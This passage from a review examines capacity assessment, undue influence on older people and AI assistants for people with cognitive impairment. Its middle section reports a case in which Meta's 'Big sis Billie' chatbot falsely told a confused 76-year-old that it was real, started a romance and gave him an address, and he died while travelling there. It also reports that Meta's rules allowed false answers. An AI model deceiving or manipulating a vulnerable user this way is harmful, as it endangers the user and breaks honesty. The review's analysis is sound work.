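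| Appreciation | Recognise that this concerns her own savings and her own future, including the care she may need |
| Reasoning | Compare the annuity with an alternative, such as leaving the money in the bank, in the light of what she wants |
| Expressing a choice | State a decision and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it |

Appreciation is the least obvious of these. A man may correctly repeat that people with his condition tend to lose track of their money, yet be sure it could never happen to him. He understands the information but does not apply it to himself. The English test has no separate heading for appreciation, so assessors usually deal with it under "use or weigh".

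Grisso and Appelbaum turned the framework into an interview about medical treatment, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). The clinician explains the patient's disorder and the proposed treatment, including its benefits and risks, and asks her to repeat each part in her own words. He then asks whether she believes that the diagnosis applies to her and that the treatment might help her. Next, she compares the options, describes how each would affect her daily life, and makes a choice. The clinician scores each ability separately. The MacCAT-T has no pass mark, because a score that is good enough for a decision about a flu vaccine may be too low for one about heart surgery.

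Assessors do not always agree on whether a person has capacity. McWilliams and colleagues cite a study of 55 newly admitted psychiatric in-patients in which assessors mostly agreed, whether they interviewed the patient separately or watched the same film. Agreement was more modest when experienced psychiatrists judged whether 188 people with Alzheimer's disease could consent to research. The second result is more relevant to people with cognitive decline, and it suggests that the outcome in borderline cases depends partly on who does the assessment.

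The psychologist Peter Lichtenberg developed a rating scale for assessing a person's capacity to make a financial decision she is actually facing. The interviewer asks what the decision is, what she hopes to achieve, how it will affect her finances, who will benefit and whose idea it was. Because of the last question, the scale partly assesses undue influence as well as capacity.

There are several tools for capacity to make a will, which Kenepp and colleagues and Economou and Kontos review:

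| Tool | How it works | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Capacity Questionnaire | Lawyers screen clients with true-or-false, multiple-choice and open questions | No data on its validity or reliability |
| Testamentary Capacity Assessment Tool | A short test of memory, financial knowledge, intentions and judgment | Developers compared scores with the opinions of a forensic psychiatrist and a senior judge; complex cases still need an expert |
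| Testamentary Capacity Instrument | An interview based on the *Banks* criteria, with scoring rules | Good agreement between raters in preliminary data; no cut-off score; not readily available to clinicians |
| Contemporaneous Assessment Instrument | An interview with the person and people who know her, plus a review of documents | Takes in a wide range of evidence, but the result rests on the clinician's judgment |

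Clinicians often rely on short screening tests of memory and thinking. Economou and Kontos warn that the most common one is not a valid measure of capacity to make a will, since it is not sensitive to problems with judgment and reasoning. Longer test batteries come closer to measuring that capacity. In one study of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, tests of planning, verbal memory and general knowledge together accounted for over 70% of the variation in scores on the Testamentary Capacity Instrument. That link is strong, but the sample was small and the finding does not account for family quarrels or the size of an estate.

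Some people also perform better in an interview than in daily life. Assessors who work with brain injury call this the "frontal lobe paradox". A person can explain the risks of a decision well in the office and then do the opposite at home. Even a carefully validated verbal test can miss this completely.

Experts still disagree about how much a diagnosis should count. Nguyen and colleagues contrast two papers on this question. Kenepp and colleagues cite earlier work in which intact cognitive abilities are expected, while Roche argues that a person with dementia or MCI can still have capacity if they meet the legal criteria. Roche's view fits *Banks* better. Nguyen and colleagues also found that there was still no standard procedure for assessing capacity to make a will.

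### Supported decision-making

Supported decision-making means helping a person understand and make her own decision. English law requires some of this help before anyone may conclude that she lacks capacity. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give two examples of practicable steps: making sure she is somewhere she feels comfortable, and bringing in an expert to help her express her views. If she still cannot decide, others may decide for her in her best interests, but section 4 of the Act requires them to consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and her values.

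Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and obliges states to support them in exercising it. Legal capacity here means the standing to make decisions that the law recognises, which is different from the mental ability that clinicians test. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 as requiring states to abolish regimes in which one person decides for another. On that reading, a low score on a capacity test could justify giving someone more help, but never taking the decision away from them.

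The committee's position reflects how much people lose when others start deciding for them. It is harder to apply to someone with severe dementia who can't express any preference about an operation. Someone else has to make that decision, even if that person is called a supporter.

People who help someone make decisions can also influence those decisions. For example, a daughter who explains her mother's options to her also chooses which ones to mention. McWilliams and colleagues note that the convention requires decisions to be "free of conflict of interest and undue influence". They cite scholars who argue that supporters may project their own interests onto the person they are helping, even when they mean well.

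Some evidence suggests that well-chosen support works. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment in which healthy older adults read legal documents about a reverse mortgage, a loan against their home's value. Those who also completed a self-evaluation worksheet based on the documents understood reverse mortgages better and were less interested in getting one, apparently because the worksheet made them think about the drawbacks. The experiment did not include people with cognitive impairment, who may need a different kind of help.

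### What makes a person easier to influence

*Susceptibility to Undue Influence* (Herrmann, Whaley and colleagues, 2021), a review by two psychiatrists and two lawyers, explains several ways illness and dependence make people susceptible.

A woman with poor memory may believe an influencer who tells her that she has already agreed to change her will, or that her son never visits. Depression, which is common in the early stages of MCI and dementia, can make her very responsive to attention and promises of care. Suspicion may protect her from a manipulative stranger, but an influencer can also direct it at the rest of her family. If she cannot manage at home alone, he may be able to pressure her just by mentioning a nursing home.

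It takes less pressure to overcome the will of someone who is less able to resist. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that modest pressure might be undue for someone who is isolated, depressed and cognitively impaired, while overcoming a healthy person's will would take considerable pressure. They admit that these views come from clinical experience, since no studies show how much each condition adds to susceptibility.

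Several authors have condensed such experience into models, often with memorable names:

| Model | Elements |
|---|---|
| SCAM | Susceptibility of the victim; confidential relationship with the abuser; active procurement of assets; monetary loss |
| IDEAL | Isolation; dependency; emotional manipulation or exploitation of a vulnerability; acquiescence; loss |
| CULT | Keeping the person unaware; controlling her time and environment; creating dependency; replacing old behaviour and attitudes with new ones; allowing no criticism |
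| SODR | Susceptibility of the victim; opportunity for influence; disposition of the influencer to use it; result |

The models overlap a good deal, and nearly all include dependence or a relationship of trust, but they differ in whether they require a financial loss. SCAM and IDEAL both end with a loss, which suits property disputes. CULT describes a process of control that could be complete before the victim has given anything away, so it may be more useful for intervening early.

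After California adopted its statutory definition, Quinn and colleagues developed a screening tool for Adult Protective Services, the agencies that investigate suspected abuse of vulnerable adults. They drew on published research, focus groups and interviews with experts. The tool is a checklist organized under the statute's four factors. It helps social workers record what they see in an orderly way, but it doesn't measure whether undue influence took place.

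In 2021, Herrmann and colleagues found no study that had tested the validity or reliability of this checklist or any other formal tool for assessing undue influence. *Assessing Undue Influence* had reached the same conclusion about instruments for measuring it five years earlier. So there was no evidence that two social workers would tick the same boxes for the same client, or that clients with more ticks were more likely to be victims.

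The longer lists of warning signs also fit too many families. The signs Herrmann and colleagues compiled from the literature include being female, over 75, widowed or financially independent, and living alone. Their signs of a likely influencer include living with the person, being a child who lives elsewhere, being a more distant relative, and being a carer. Almost any family with an elderly widow would match several of these, so even a long list of matches proves very little, though it may be a reason to ask questions.

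Estimates of how often older people face such pressure are also rough. Herrmann and colleagues cite a Canadian survey, published in 1992, in which 0.4% of over 2,000 older adults reported that someone had tried to influence them to change their will. In an Irish study, over 10% of nursing home staff had seen either a solicitor visit a resident who seemed to lack capacity or a resident come under undue pressure to change a will. The two figures are compatible because each member of staff sees many residents. Neither figure includes people who did not realise what was happening.

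### What an expert can tell a court

Judges listen to experts on undue influence even though the tools for assessing it are weak. *Assessing Undue Influence* cites a study in which 84% of 119 American probate judges called expert mental health testimony on the subject somewhat or extremely influential. The review therefore uses California's four factors to propose limits on what such experts should say.

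Experts can help most in assessing the victim's vulnerability, meaning her mental impairments and dependence on other people. They can also say something about how she perceived the influencer's authority. For example, a woman whose planning and judgment have declined may believe that nobody could replace her carer, which gives the carer far more power than the job normally would. A good question for the expert is whether she could have said no to the carer.

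Experts discussing the influencer's tactics should mostly confine themselves to how the person probably reacted emotionally and whether the influencer should have noticed her vulnerability. They should not comment on whether the result was fair. They also should not normally tell the court that undue influence took place, since much of that question lies outside their expertise. The review allows a possible exception for an expert who examined the person around the time she signed and saw enough to form a reliable opinion.

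Other guidance gives experts a bigger role. A task force of the International Psychogeriatric Association recommended looking at how a person's wills had changed over the years, and suggested that more red flags make undue influence more likely. A 2008 handbook for psychologists, from the American Bar Association and the American Psychological Association, told clinicians to determine the motives of family members. *Assessing Undue Influence* rejects both recommendations, arguing that it is hard enough to assess one person's vulnerability, especially after her death, without also having to work out what her relatives were thinking.

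Herrmann and colleagues take a middle position. They regard a significant change in the pattern of someone's wills as perhaps one of the strongest signs of undue influence, but would leave it to the court to decide what the change means. This narrower role for the expert seems right while the warning signs remain untested, because an expert who counted them would give the judge a number that looks scientific but that nobody knows how to interpret.

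### How assessors work in practice

Most capacity assessments never reach a court. Between February 2019 and January 2020, Ariyo, McWilliams and colleagues surveyed 611 professionals, half of them social workers, for *Experiences of assessing mental capacity in England and Wales* (2021). Most were confident in their assessments, and 53% carried out more than 25 a year.

Only nine people (1.5%) used a tool designed specifically to assess capacity. About a third used a structured aid, most often a form for recording the assessment, and 7.5% used a screening test for cognitive impairment.

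Undue influence was a familiar worry. Asked how often they were concerned that other people had unduly influenced a person's wishes, 57% answered "sometimes" and 18% "quite frequently". The average answers differed by profession:

| Profession | Respondents | Average concern about undue influence (1 = low, 5 = high) |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitors | 8 | 3.75 |
| Speech and language therapists | 12 | 3.33 |
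| Clinical psychologists | 46 | 3.15 |
| Social workers | 307 | 2.94 |
| Nurses | 62 | 2.89 |
| Occupational therapists | 16 | 2.81 |
| Psychiatrists | 89 | 2.74 |
| Other doctors | 30 | 2.53 |

Eight solicitors are too few to represent their profession, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. Still, doctors reported the least concern. Ariyo and colleagues suggest that doctors may be less familiar with the concept, though they may also see fewer of the financial decisions in which it tends to arise.

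McWilliams and colleagues then interviewed 44 professionals, this time with roughly equal numbers of social workers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, other doctors and lawyers. The interviewees described serious malign influence as rare. This need not contradict the survey, because an assessor can often have passing concerns but seldom meet a clear case. Assessors may also be missing cases, since several interviewees said they had never had training or guidance on the subject.

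The psychologists and lawyers disagreed on whether influence belongs in a capacity assessment. One clinical psychologist wanted to keep the two apart. She explained that a victim of domestic violence can argue well in an office that nobody should live with an abusive man, and then go home to her abuser. Another psychologist thought that colleagues overlook coercion because they have memorized the four parts of the legal test, and coercion is not one of them. A lawyer wondered whether severe coercive control could itself count as a disturbance of the mind, which would bring its victims under the Act.

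If a person has capacity, the *Mental Capacity Act* does not protect her from the person who is influencing her. Professionals must then turn to the High Court, which has a separate power to protect vulnerable adults. One psychologist suspected that many people pass every part of the capacity test, particularly on managing money, and are "still being ripped off".

Others worried more about interference. Some saw "undue influence" as a label that professionals attach to relatives who disagree with them. One social worker objected to treating a carer's different opinion as a conflict of interest, and called such disagreement normal life. Several pointed out that assessors influence people too. A patient who knows that doctors can detain her if she refuses to enter hospital is not entirely free when she agrees to go in.

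There was more agreement on method, and nearly everyone tried to see the person alone. One psychologist first watched a couple together, found the woman very controlling, and sent her out of the room. The man then showed that he had the capacity to give away a chunk of his money. The psychologist thought the gift very unwise but accepted that it was the man's choice.

A private meeting does not always help, however. A social worker described a woman who still did not want to stop seeing her partner, even though he no longer had any contact with her. Video calls add another difficulty because the assessor cannot tell who else is in the room. All of this evidence comes from professionals' accounts of their own work. Neither study included observations of assessments or accounts from the people whose capacity was in question.

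### Using AI to assess capacity to make a will

Assessors have little time and few good tools, so software might help them. Economou and Kontos found that AI research in forensic psychiatry had mostly focused on predicting violence and reoffending, with little work on capacity. They outlined a possible tool to support experts who assess capacity to make a will, but did not trial it.

The expert would ask the person "what" questions, such as what a will does and what she owns, and "why" questions, such as why she is leaving the house to her niece. The software would first filter out answers that a language disorder had distorted, by checking her word choice, her grammar and whether her sentences made sense. It would then help assess the reasoning in the remaining answers and explain its conclusions to the expert, who would make the judgment.

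Economou and Kontos insisted on explanations partly because European data protection law generally prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects and, as they read it, gives people a right to an explanation. Their other reason was that a model that only finds patterns in data may pick up a spurious correlation, and an expert who cannot see how the model reached its result would not notice.

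The filter is a serious weakness. Some dementias damage language early, and a person who cannot find the right words may still know exactly who she wants to have her house. The tool would have to discard her answers, even though people like her are among the hardest to assess without help. AI systems have become far better at interpreting imperfect speech since 2023, so this part may now be easier to build.

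Even with better language skills, the tool would need suitable training data. Economou and Kontos say it would need a collection of explanations from people with different levels of capacity, along with expert judgments of each person. Where experts disagree, as the psychiatrists did about people with Alzheimer's disease, the software would learn their disagreements or the habits of whoever supplied the ratings. It would also need information about each person's property and family, because an answer that is adequate for a simple will can be inadequate for a complicated one.

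Another flaw in the proposal concerns freedom more than accuracy. One of its checks is "decision correctness", for example whether a decision is consistent with the beneficiaries' relation to the person making the will. A woman who left everything to her carer and nothing to her children could fail this check however good her reasons were. Spivack accuses judges of favouring conventional families in this way, and software could do the same with every will it examined.

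## The death of Thongbue Wongbandue and what a single case shows

Influence mostly happens in private, but there is unusually direct evidence of it in the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey. Before his death, he had been talking to a chatbot on Facebook Messenger, and his family found the whole conversation on his phone.

They gave the transcript to Reuters, which published *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) in August 2025. Nearly everything the public knows about the case comes from this report. *Incident 1180* (2025) in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms linked to AI, lists no other source and uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" in its summary. Most later articles retell the Reuters story, so they add little confirmation.

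### From the stroke to the train

Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017, on his 68th birthday. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the focus to work in a professional kitchen or cook at home. Apart from his wife and children, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he often messaged friends in Thailand late into the night. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and he got lost while walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Reuters mentions no diagnosis, so "cognitively impaired" is his family's and the reporter's description.

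The chatbot was a companion called "Big sis Billie". Meta, which owns Facebook, had created the persona itself, as a variant of a character it launched in 2023 with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The chatbot introduced itself to users as an older sister and confidante. Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. The whole transcript is about a thousand words long.

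Wongbandue called the chatbot, Billie, his sister and invited her to visit him. The chatbot asked whether he meant a sisterly sleepover or something more. In often garbled messages, he conveyed that he had had a stroke, was confused, and liked her. When he wrote that he wouldn't die before meeting her, the chatbot replied that its feelings went beyond sisterly love. He suggested they wait and meet first, and it then offered to come to New Jersey that weekend.

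Wongbandue said he could visit her instead, and asked several times whether she was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" the chatbot replied. When he asked where she lived, it gave him a door code and a New York City address that would look made up to many readers, 123 Main Street, apartment 404.

This seems to be only partly a case of sycophancy. His daughter Julie thought the chatbot was giving him what he wanted to hear, but he never asked for romantic roleplay. The chatbot introduced the romance, continued it after he had asked to wait, and turned his vague invitation into a plan for the weekend.

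On 25 March, Wongbandue packed a suitcase. Linda reminded him that he no longer knew anyone in New York, and suspected somebody was luring him there to rob him. She put Julie on the phone, took him on an errand to the hardware store, got him talking to the neighbours and finally hid his phone. His son called the police. At 8:45 pm, Wongbandue set off for the station at a jog. The family followed him on a tracking device for about two miles, until it stopped near a car park at Rutgers University, where he had fallen and injured his head and neck. Doctors restored his pulse but found he was brain dead. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

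### Why the safeguards failed

Meta had put a notice at the top of the chat: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. Anyone can miss a notice like this, but a person with a failing memory may also read it, understand it and forget it before he needs it. Wongbandue needed it when he asked whether Billie was real. Some American states have passed laws on repeating such notices, either before or after Reuters reported the case.

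The letters "AI" stayed on the screen in small type under Billie's name. But her profile picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. The mark might suggest an authentic Meta chatbot to a user who knows the conventions, but a user who doesn't could just as reasonably conclude that Meta had checked who Billie was. The chat also sat in the same inbox as his messages from family and friends. Alison Lee, a former researcher at Meta, told Reuters that placing chatbots among personal messages makes them seem more human.

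The family's reaction suggests that cognitive impairment was not the only problem. When they opened the inbox the next day, Julie, who already knew that AI characters existed, understood from the label at once that Billie was an AI. Linda, a retired nurse, had to ask what that meant.

The chatbot gave a false answer to Wongbandue's direct question. A true answer could have been the best safeguard, because it would have come at the right moment and in words he could follow. He had also told the chatbot about his stroke and his confusion, but the replies that Reuters quotes show no sign that this made it more careful.

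His family tried hard to stop him, but they thought he was going to meet a human swindler. They learned about the chatbot only when he was already in hospital. If they had known earlier, they could at least have told him that nobody was at the address. That might not have worked, because he trusted Billie and had already brushed off the people closest to him.

The police officers told Linda they could not stop him from leaving. They persuaded him to carry the tracking device in his jacket, which let the family see where he was but could not prevent a fall. The police department did not answer Reuters' questions, so its legal reasoning is unknown. Presumably the officers saw an adult who wanted to catch a train, and no doctor or court had found that he was unable to make that decision. It is hard to blame them, because if police could detain every older person whose relatives thought a trip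 unwise, many people with mild impairment would lose their freedom to travel.

### What Meta's rules allowed

Reuters also obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. A companion article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The standards set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots, but noted that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal.

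| Chatbot behaviour | Meta's standards | After Reuters asked about them |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sensual conversation with children | Allowed | Meta removed the passages and called them erroneous |
| Romantic roleplay with adults | Allowed | No change |
| Giving users false information | Allowed | No change |
| Telling users that it is a real person | No restriction | Reuters reports no change |
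| Proposing to meet in person | No restriction | Reuters reports no change |

The standards did prohibit definitive legal, medical or financial advice in words such as "I recommend". An assistant following these rules could not have told Ruth that it recommended the annuity, but it could have told her that it was a real person. Meta seems to have thought more about the risk of bad advice than about the risk that a user would mistake the chatbot for a person.

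Wongbandue had said that he was confused, had not set up a role-play, and repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, so there was good reason to treat the question as sincere. A user who knows that Billie is a character may want the chatbot to stay in role when he asks the same question, and there is a case for letting adults have romantic conversations with software if they want to. Linda could see a use for digital companions, for instance to help someone out of a depression, though she objected to the flirting.

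Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded product managers for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this, and it declined to discuss Wongbandue's death or explain why its chatbots could claim to be human. It did say that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner and did not purport to be.

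### What changed afterwards

Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tested Big sis Billie and other Meta personas. They still flirted, often suggested meeting in person without prompting, and assured the reporter that they were real. Billie proposed a date at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan. These tests help corroborate the family's transcript because they independently reproduced its main features.

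According to The Decoder, the persona's Instagram account later went offline. TechRound reports that Reuters also spent several weeks testing chatbots that imitated celebrities. Many insisted they were the real actors or musicians and invited users to meet. Meta removed about a dozen of the chatbots.

Politicians concentrated on children. Senator Josh Hawley's September 2025 letter to Zuckerberg about a Senate subcommittee's investigation of Meta, *Hawley Letter to Meta* (2025), opens with the harm that chatbots do to minors. Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that Meta had announced new chatbot rules for teenage users and that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into chatbot safety. Robert Mahari of Stanford had warned about this focus a few days after the Reuters report. In Tech Policy Press'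 *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), he pointed out that the victim was an adult and worried that policymakers would rely too much on age limits, which would not have protected Wongbandue, who was 76.

Meta's newer chatbot, Muse, has drawn similar complaints. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026), published in November, reports that Muse sexts while playing real people. A woman named Vanniall tested whether it would stop a fan scenario that pushed boundaries, and found that it only encouraged such behaviour. These findings do not show whether Muse would tell a confused user that it was human.

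There seems to be no lawsuit over Wongbandue's death, so no court has tested the family's account or required Meta to produce its records. The retired judge John Browning opens his law review article *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (2026) with the death, but the lawsuits he then introduces concern other people.

### How far one case can take the argument

A single case can refute a general claim. Wongbandue's conversation would be a counterexample if a developer argued that an opening notice and a small label were enough to tell every user that a companion is software. It also shows that a chatbot can lead a user from an accidental first message to a real journey, even if he has mentioned his confusion and asked the right question. The evidence for the order of events is good because it includes the transcript and the record of his movements. The evidence about his mental state is weaker because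 it depends on his relatives' memories and on messages that he may have typed badly for reasons other than confusion.

A single case does not show how common the harm is. Estimating that would require knowing how many people with cognitive impairment talked to Billie, how many believed she was real, and how many acted on that belief. The reporter's tests suggest that the chatbot routinely behaved this way, so other users probably received similar messages, but the tests do not show how many were deceived.

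It is also uncertain what would have happened without the chatbot's false answers. Julie thought that her father would probably have stayed at home if it had not claimed to be real. His repeated questions support her view, because they suggest that he wanted reassurance before he accepted the invitation. The false answers are less clearly linked to his fall. The death certificate gives "blunt force injuries of the neck" as the cause of death, which does not explain why he fell. Hurrying in the dark to meet Billie put him at risk that evening, but he was confused and had recently got lost near his home, so he might have come to harm on another outing. A human swindler could have sent him the same messages.

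Clinicians can sometimes provide better evidence about the patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The case report includes chat excerpts in which the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. It also gives a diagnosis and identifies another cause, the substances that had triggered his mania, but nobody can say how ill he would have become without the chatbot.

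### Other users with cognitive impairment

Well-documented cases of chatbots harming users with dementia or MCI are hard to find. Most known cases involve younger people, and in some the victim was not the user. For example, Fortune (2025) reported a lawsuit over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son had been talking to ChatGPT.

The largest collection of reports does not fill this gap. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), clinicians coded 185 accounts that a support group had gathered through its website. About half came from the affected people and most of the rest from relatives and partners. The clinicians found delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The median age was 35, and about three quarters of the people whose age was known were 45 or younger. The table of earlier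 diagnoses has no category for dementia.

That does not mean people with dementia are safe. The accounts came from volunteers who wanted to report harm, so Morrin and colleagues warn that they do not show how common such harm is or what caused it. Someone who has forgotten a conversation, or still believes what was said in it, is unlikely to report it. Loss of insight was 38 percentage points more common in accounts by others than in first-hand accounts. Wongbandue could not have reported his own case, and his family discovered the chatbot only because they searched his phone after the fall.

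In *Do AI chatbots used for Alzheimer's disease patients risk worsening psychosis?* (2026), the biochemist Bor Luen Tang argues that the danger may be greatest in early decline, when people can still hold long conversations with a chatbot. Alzheimer's disease can itself cause delusions, which a sycophantic chatbot might strengthen. This is plausible, but Tang reports no case of it. He also cites a survey in which daily AI users aged 45 to 64 had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. That survey concerns a different illness in a mostly younger group, and it does not show that AI use caused the depression.

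Wongbandue believed a woman in New York was real because an account with a check mark told him so. He does not seem to have developed a delusion on his own that the chatbot then confirmed. A developer could fix much of the problem in a case like his by making the chatbot answer truthfully, but a delusion may persist despite repeated truthful answers.

The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a supervised study in which eight people with early-stage dementia tried MindTalker, a chatbot based on GPT-4, for about a month. They valued the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation, and stressed that the chatbot could not replace human contact. Eight people are too few to reliably detect an uncommon harm. If one user in ten came to harm, there would be a 43% chance that none of the eight did. Clinical therapists also helped design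 MindTalker, so a good experience with it may not carry over to a companion chatbot on a social network.

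## What people with cognitive impairment and their carers say and do

The eight people who tried MindTalker were judging a real chatbot, whereas most research on what people with cognitive impairment want from an assistant asks them to imagine one. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is also an exception, an interview study of 45 people who already used AI tools. Their doctors had graded their impairment as mild, moderate or severe, so "mild" may include mild dementia as well as MCI. Most of the tools were for health, such as apps that answer questions about symptoms or train the memory, but 12 of the 45 people used an AI companion.

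In one of Chang and colleagues' storyboards, an imaginary household "bot" tells a woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large sums. In another, the bot locks the front door when a man with memory problems tries to leave, and alerts his wife. For *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed older Americans and their carers about how they arranged help, and deliberately did not ask about AI. For *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, Treder, Lee and Tsvetanov (2024) ran a 20-minute online questionnaire from Cardiff and recruited through dementia charities in Britain and Australia. In Canada, Dosso, Martin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Designing user-centered policy for social robotics* what rules should apply to social robots, which have a physical body and interact with people.

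| Study | People with impairment who spoke for themselves | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 31 (22 mild, 9 moderate) | 14 doctors and relatives, who described 3 people with moderate and 11 with severe impairment |
| Chang and colleagues | 9 | 9 carers; 16 older people who considered themselves healthy |
| Lee and colleagues | 10 | 10 carers, 5 of whom also reported some decline |
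| Treder and colleagues | 15 | 14 relatives and professional carers |
| Dosso and colleagues | 2 | 9 carers, 6 professionals |

The five studies included 67 people with impairment in total. Samples of this size can reveal a worry but not how common it is. The interviewers spoke to no one with severe impairment.

### From suggestion to action

Many of the tools in Meng and colleagues' study had safeguards. Some gave only general advice and told the user to see a doctor, and others involved the family. One app told a 70-year-old man with mild impairment not to decide by himself, so he handed his phone to his daughter, who read the advice and told him what to do.

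People with mild impairment used AI more often than those with severe impairment, and for more open-ended purposes, such as getting an explanation or help with a decision. According to Meng and colleagues, a suggestion could therefore lead to action more easily, because the user read it, judged it and carried it out alone. When impairment was more severe, someone else usually handled the suggestion first, and it often reached the user as an instruction from a carer. Relatives opened the app only when there was a problem, chose among the options and did the clicking. One relative said that the doctor checked each suggestion before deciding whether the patient should follow it.

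The evidence for this contrast is uneven, because carers describe in some detail how they filter suggestions, but the study quotes nobody with mild impairment who followed a bad one. Several mildly impaired users complained instead that the software would not let them act. The man who handed his phone to his daughter also had mild impairment, so relatives sometimes take over at that stage too. The researchers relied on what people remembered and had no conversation logs, so they could not check how often anyone acted alone on a suggestion.

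### Who has the final say

Users with mild impairment and their carers judged the same safeguards very differently. A 60-year-old man wanted to change the time of a reminder, but the app required a second person's face first. This treated him as unable to make the decision himself, although English law would presume that he could. A 67-year-old man objected to having to consult his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A 66-year-old woman said the extra steps and the involvement of other people had turned tasks she could do alone into a burden.

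Doctors and relatives cared more about predictability and having someone accountable. One doctor was glad when the software flagged uncertainty, because she worried that patients would take in wrong information.

Complaints were rarer when impairment was more severe, but this does not necessarily mean that people minded less. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him, since he could feel his mind slowing down. That is good evidence that some people come to want more protection, but most of the evidence from this group is second-hand. A man whose relative had severe impairment reported that she "just does whatever she's told" and showed no sign of minding. Meng and colleagues point out that such a person may have adapted, may have a carer who deals with the annoyances, or may no longer be able to object. They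 also interviewed different people at each stage rather than following the same people over time.

Chang and colleagues found a similar difference between people who considered themselves healthy and people who thought their memory was declining. Those who considered themselves healthy wanted a bot that stayed in the background and did only what they told it. Many of them also feared that accepting help would make dementia more likely. Those who thought their memory was declining wanted a more active bot that would join family discussions and speak for them. One 70-year-old woman proposed writing the bot into her legal paperwork while she still had her mental faculties, as she would with a will.

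The groups overlapped. Seven of the 16 "healthy" participants said on a questionnaire that they had memory problems, and only one of the nine in decline had an MCI diagnosis. Wanting an active bot may therefore have as much to do with admitting to decline as with the decline itself.

The carers in that study mostly wanted to control the bot because they felt responsible for whatever happened. A 20-year-old who looked after his mother was willing to discuss things with it but wanted to make the final decision himself. This conflicts with the hopes of the people in decline, who wanted an advocate partly because those deciding for them might not know or respect their wishes. A bot controlled by the carer could do little to defend those wishes if the carer disregarded them. One husband, however, did not need to have the final decision and thought that a sufficiently good AI should take part in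 decisions.

A participant in her seventies told the researchers about a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend was unhappy but would not look for another lawyer because she feared her son would stop loving her. The participant thought a bot could raise the matter without being accused of wanting something, whereas the children might accuse a boyfriend of that. Most people in the study agreed it would be harder to suspect a bot of ulterior motives.

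That belief is itself a risk. A bot has no inheritance to gain, but its developer may earn money from its advice, as in version A of Ruth's case. If Ruth thinks the assistant is neutral, she has less reason to ask who profits from the annuity. A rule that a relative must approve large transactions would help her in version A if the relative was honest. In version B, it could give the decision to the nephew who wrote the assistant's instructions.

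### Keeping secrets from the family

Lee and colleagues visited ten people aged 64 to 86 and their carers in low-income neighbourhoods, and interviewed each pair three times, a week apart. They found that the older people worked hard to keep relatives from seeing what was going on, although designers of care technology often assume that relatives should be able to see it.

An 86-year-old woman in a power wheelchair needed help every morning to put on her trousers. A neighbour usually did it, with other friends as backup, and she left her front door unlocked so they could get in. She kept this from her son. He had a job and three college-age children, and was sometimes cross that she did not call him more often, but she wanted to stay independent of him for as long as she could. Others also told each helper only what the task required. A neighbour who drove someone to an appointment might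 learn the time and the address but not the reason.

Carers also hid things from the people they cared for. A 64-year-old man proudly showed the researchers the alarms and calendar entries he used to run the household, while his wife mouthed "no". She later whispered that he often missed essential things and that she quietly dealt with them.

American courts treat secrecy as one of the warning signs of undue influence. In these households, secrecy was mostly the older person's own choice, and it protected her standing with her children. An assistant that treated every secret kept from the family as suspicious would therefore raise many false alarms. But secrecy would also make exploitation hard to notice. One participant left cheques, cash and a note of personal details on a table by the front door for the neighbours who did her banking. Nothing suggests that the neighbours abused her trust,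 but relatives who did not know about the arrangement could not have noticed if the neighbours had.

Lee and colleagues suggest that an assistant could act as an "early noticer" of missed tasks or growing clutter. It might first ask a nearby friend to help with one task, and later send distant relatives a brief summary. The participants had no chance to comment on this idea, and the woman in the wheelchair might well object to a summary for her son. The study also includes little from carers in his position, since only one of the ten carers was an adult child and half were friends or neighbours.

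Chang and colleagues asked about disclosure, and people with cognitive decline gave mixed answers. A 71-year-old woman worried that her children would question the bot about her driving and that it would "rat you out". A 69-year-old man thought his children needed to know if he often made mistakes with money. People said these things with their carer in the room, so they may have held back. Carers generally wanted the bot to tell them about problems, but not other relatives, friends or the police.

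Whether people trust an assistant with such information depends partly on who they think it works for. *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024), an earlier storyboard study by largely the same team, examined this. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, older people expected an assistant to support their independence early in their decline and to gradually side with a carer later. That leaves open who decides when the change happens and whether anyone tells the user.

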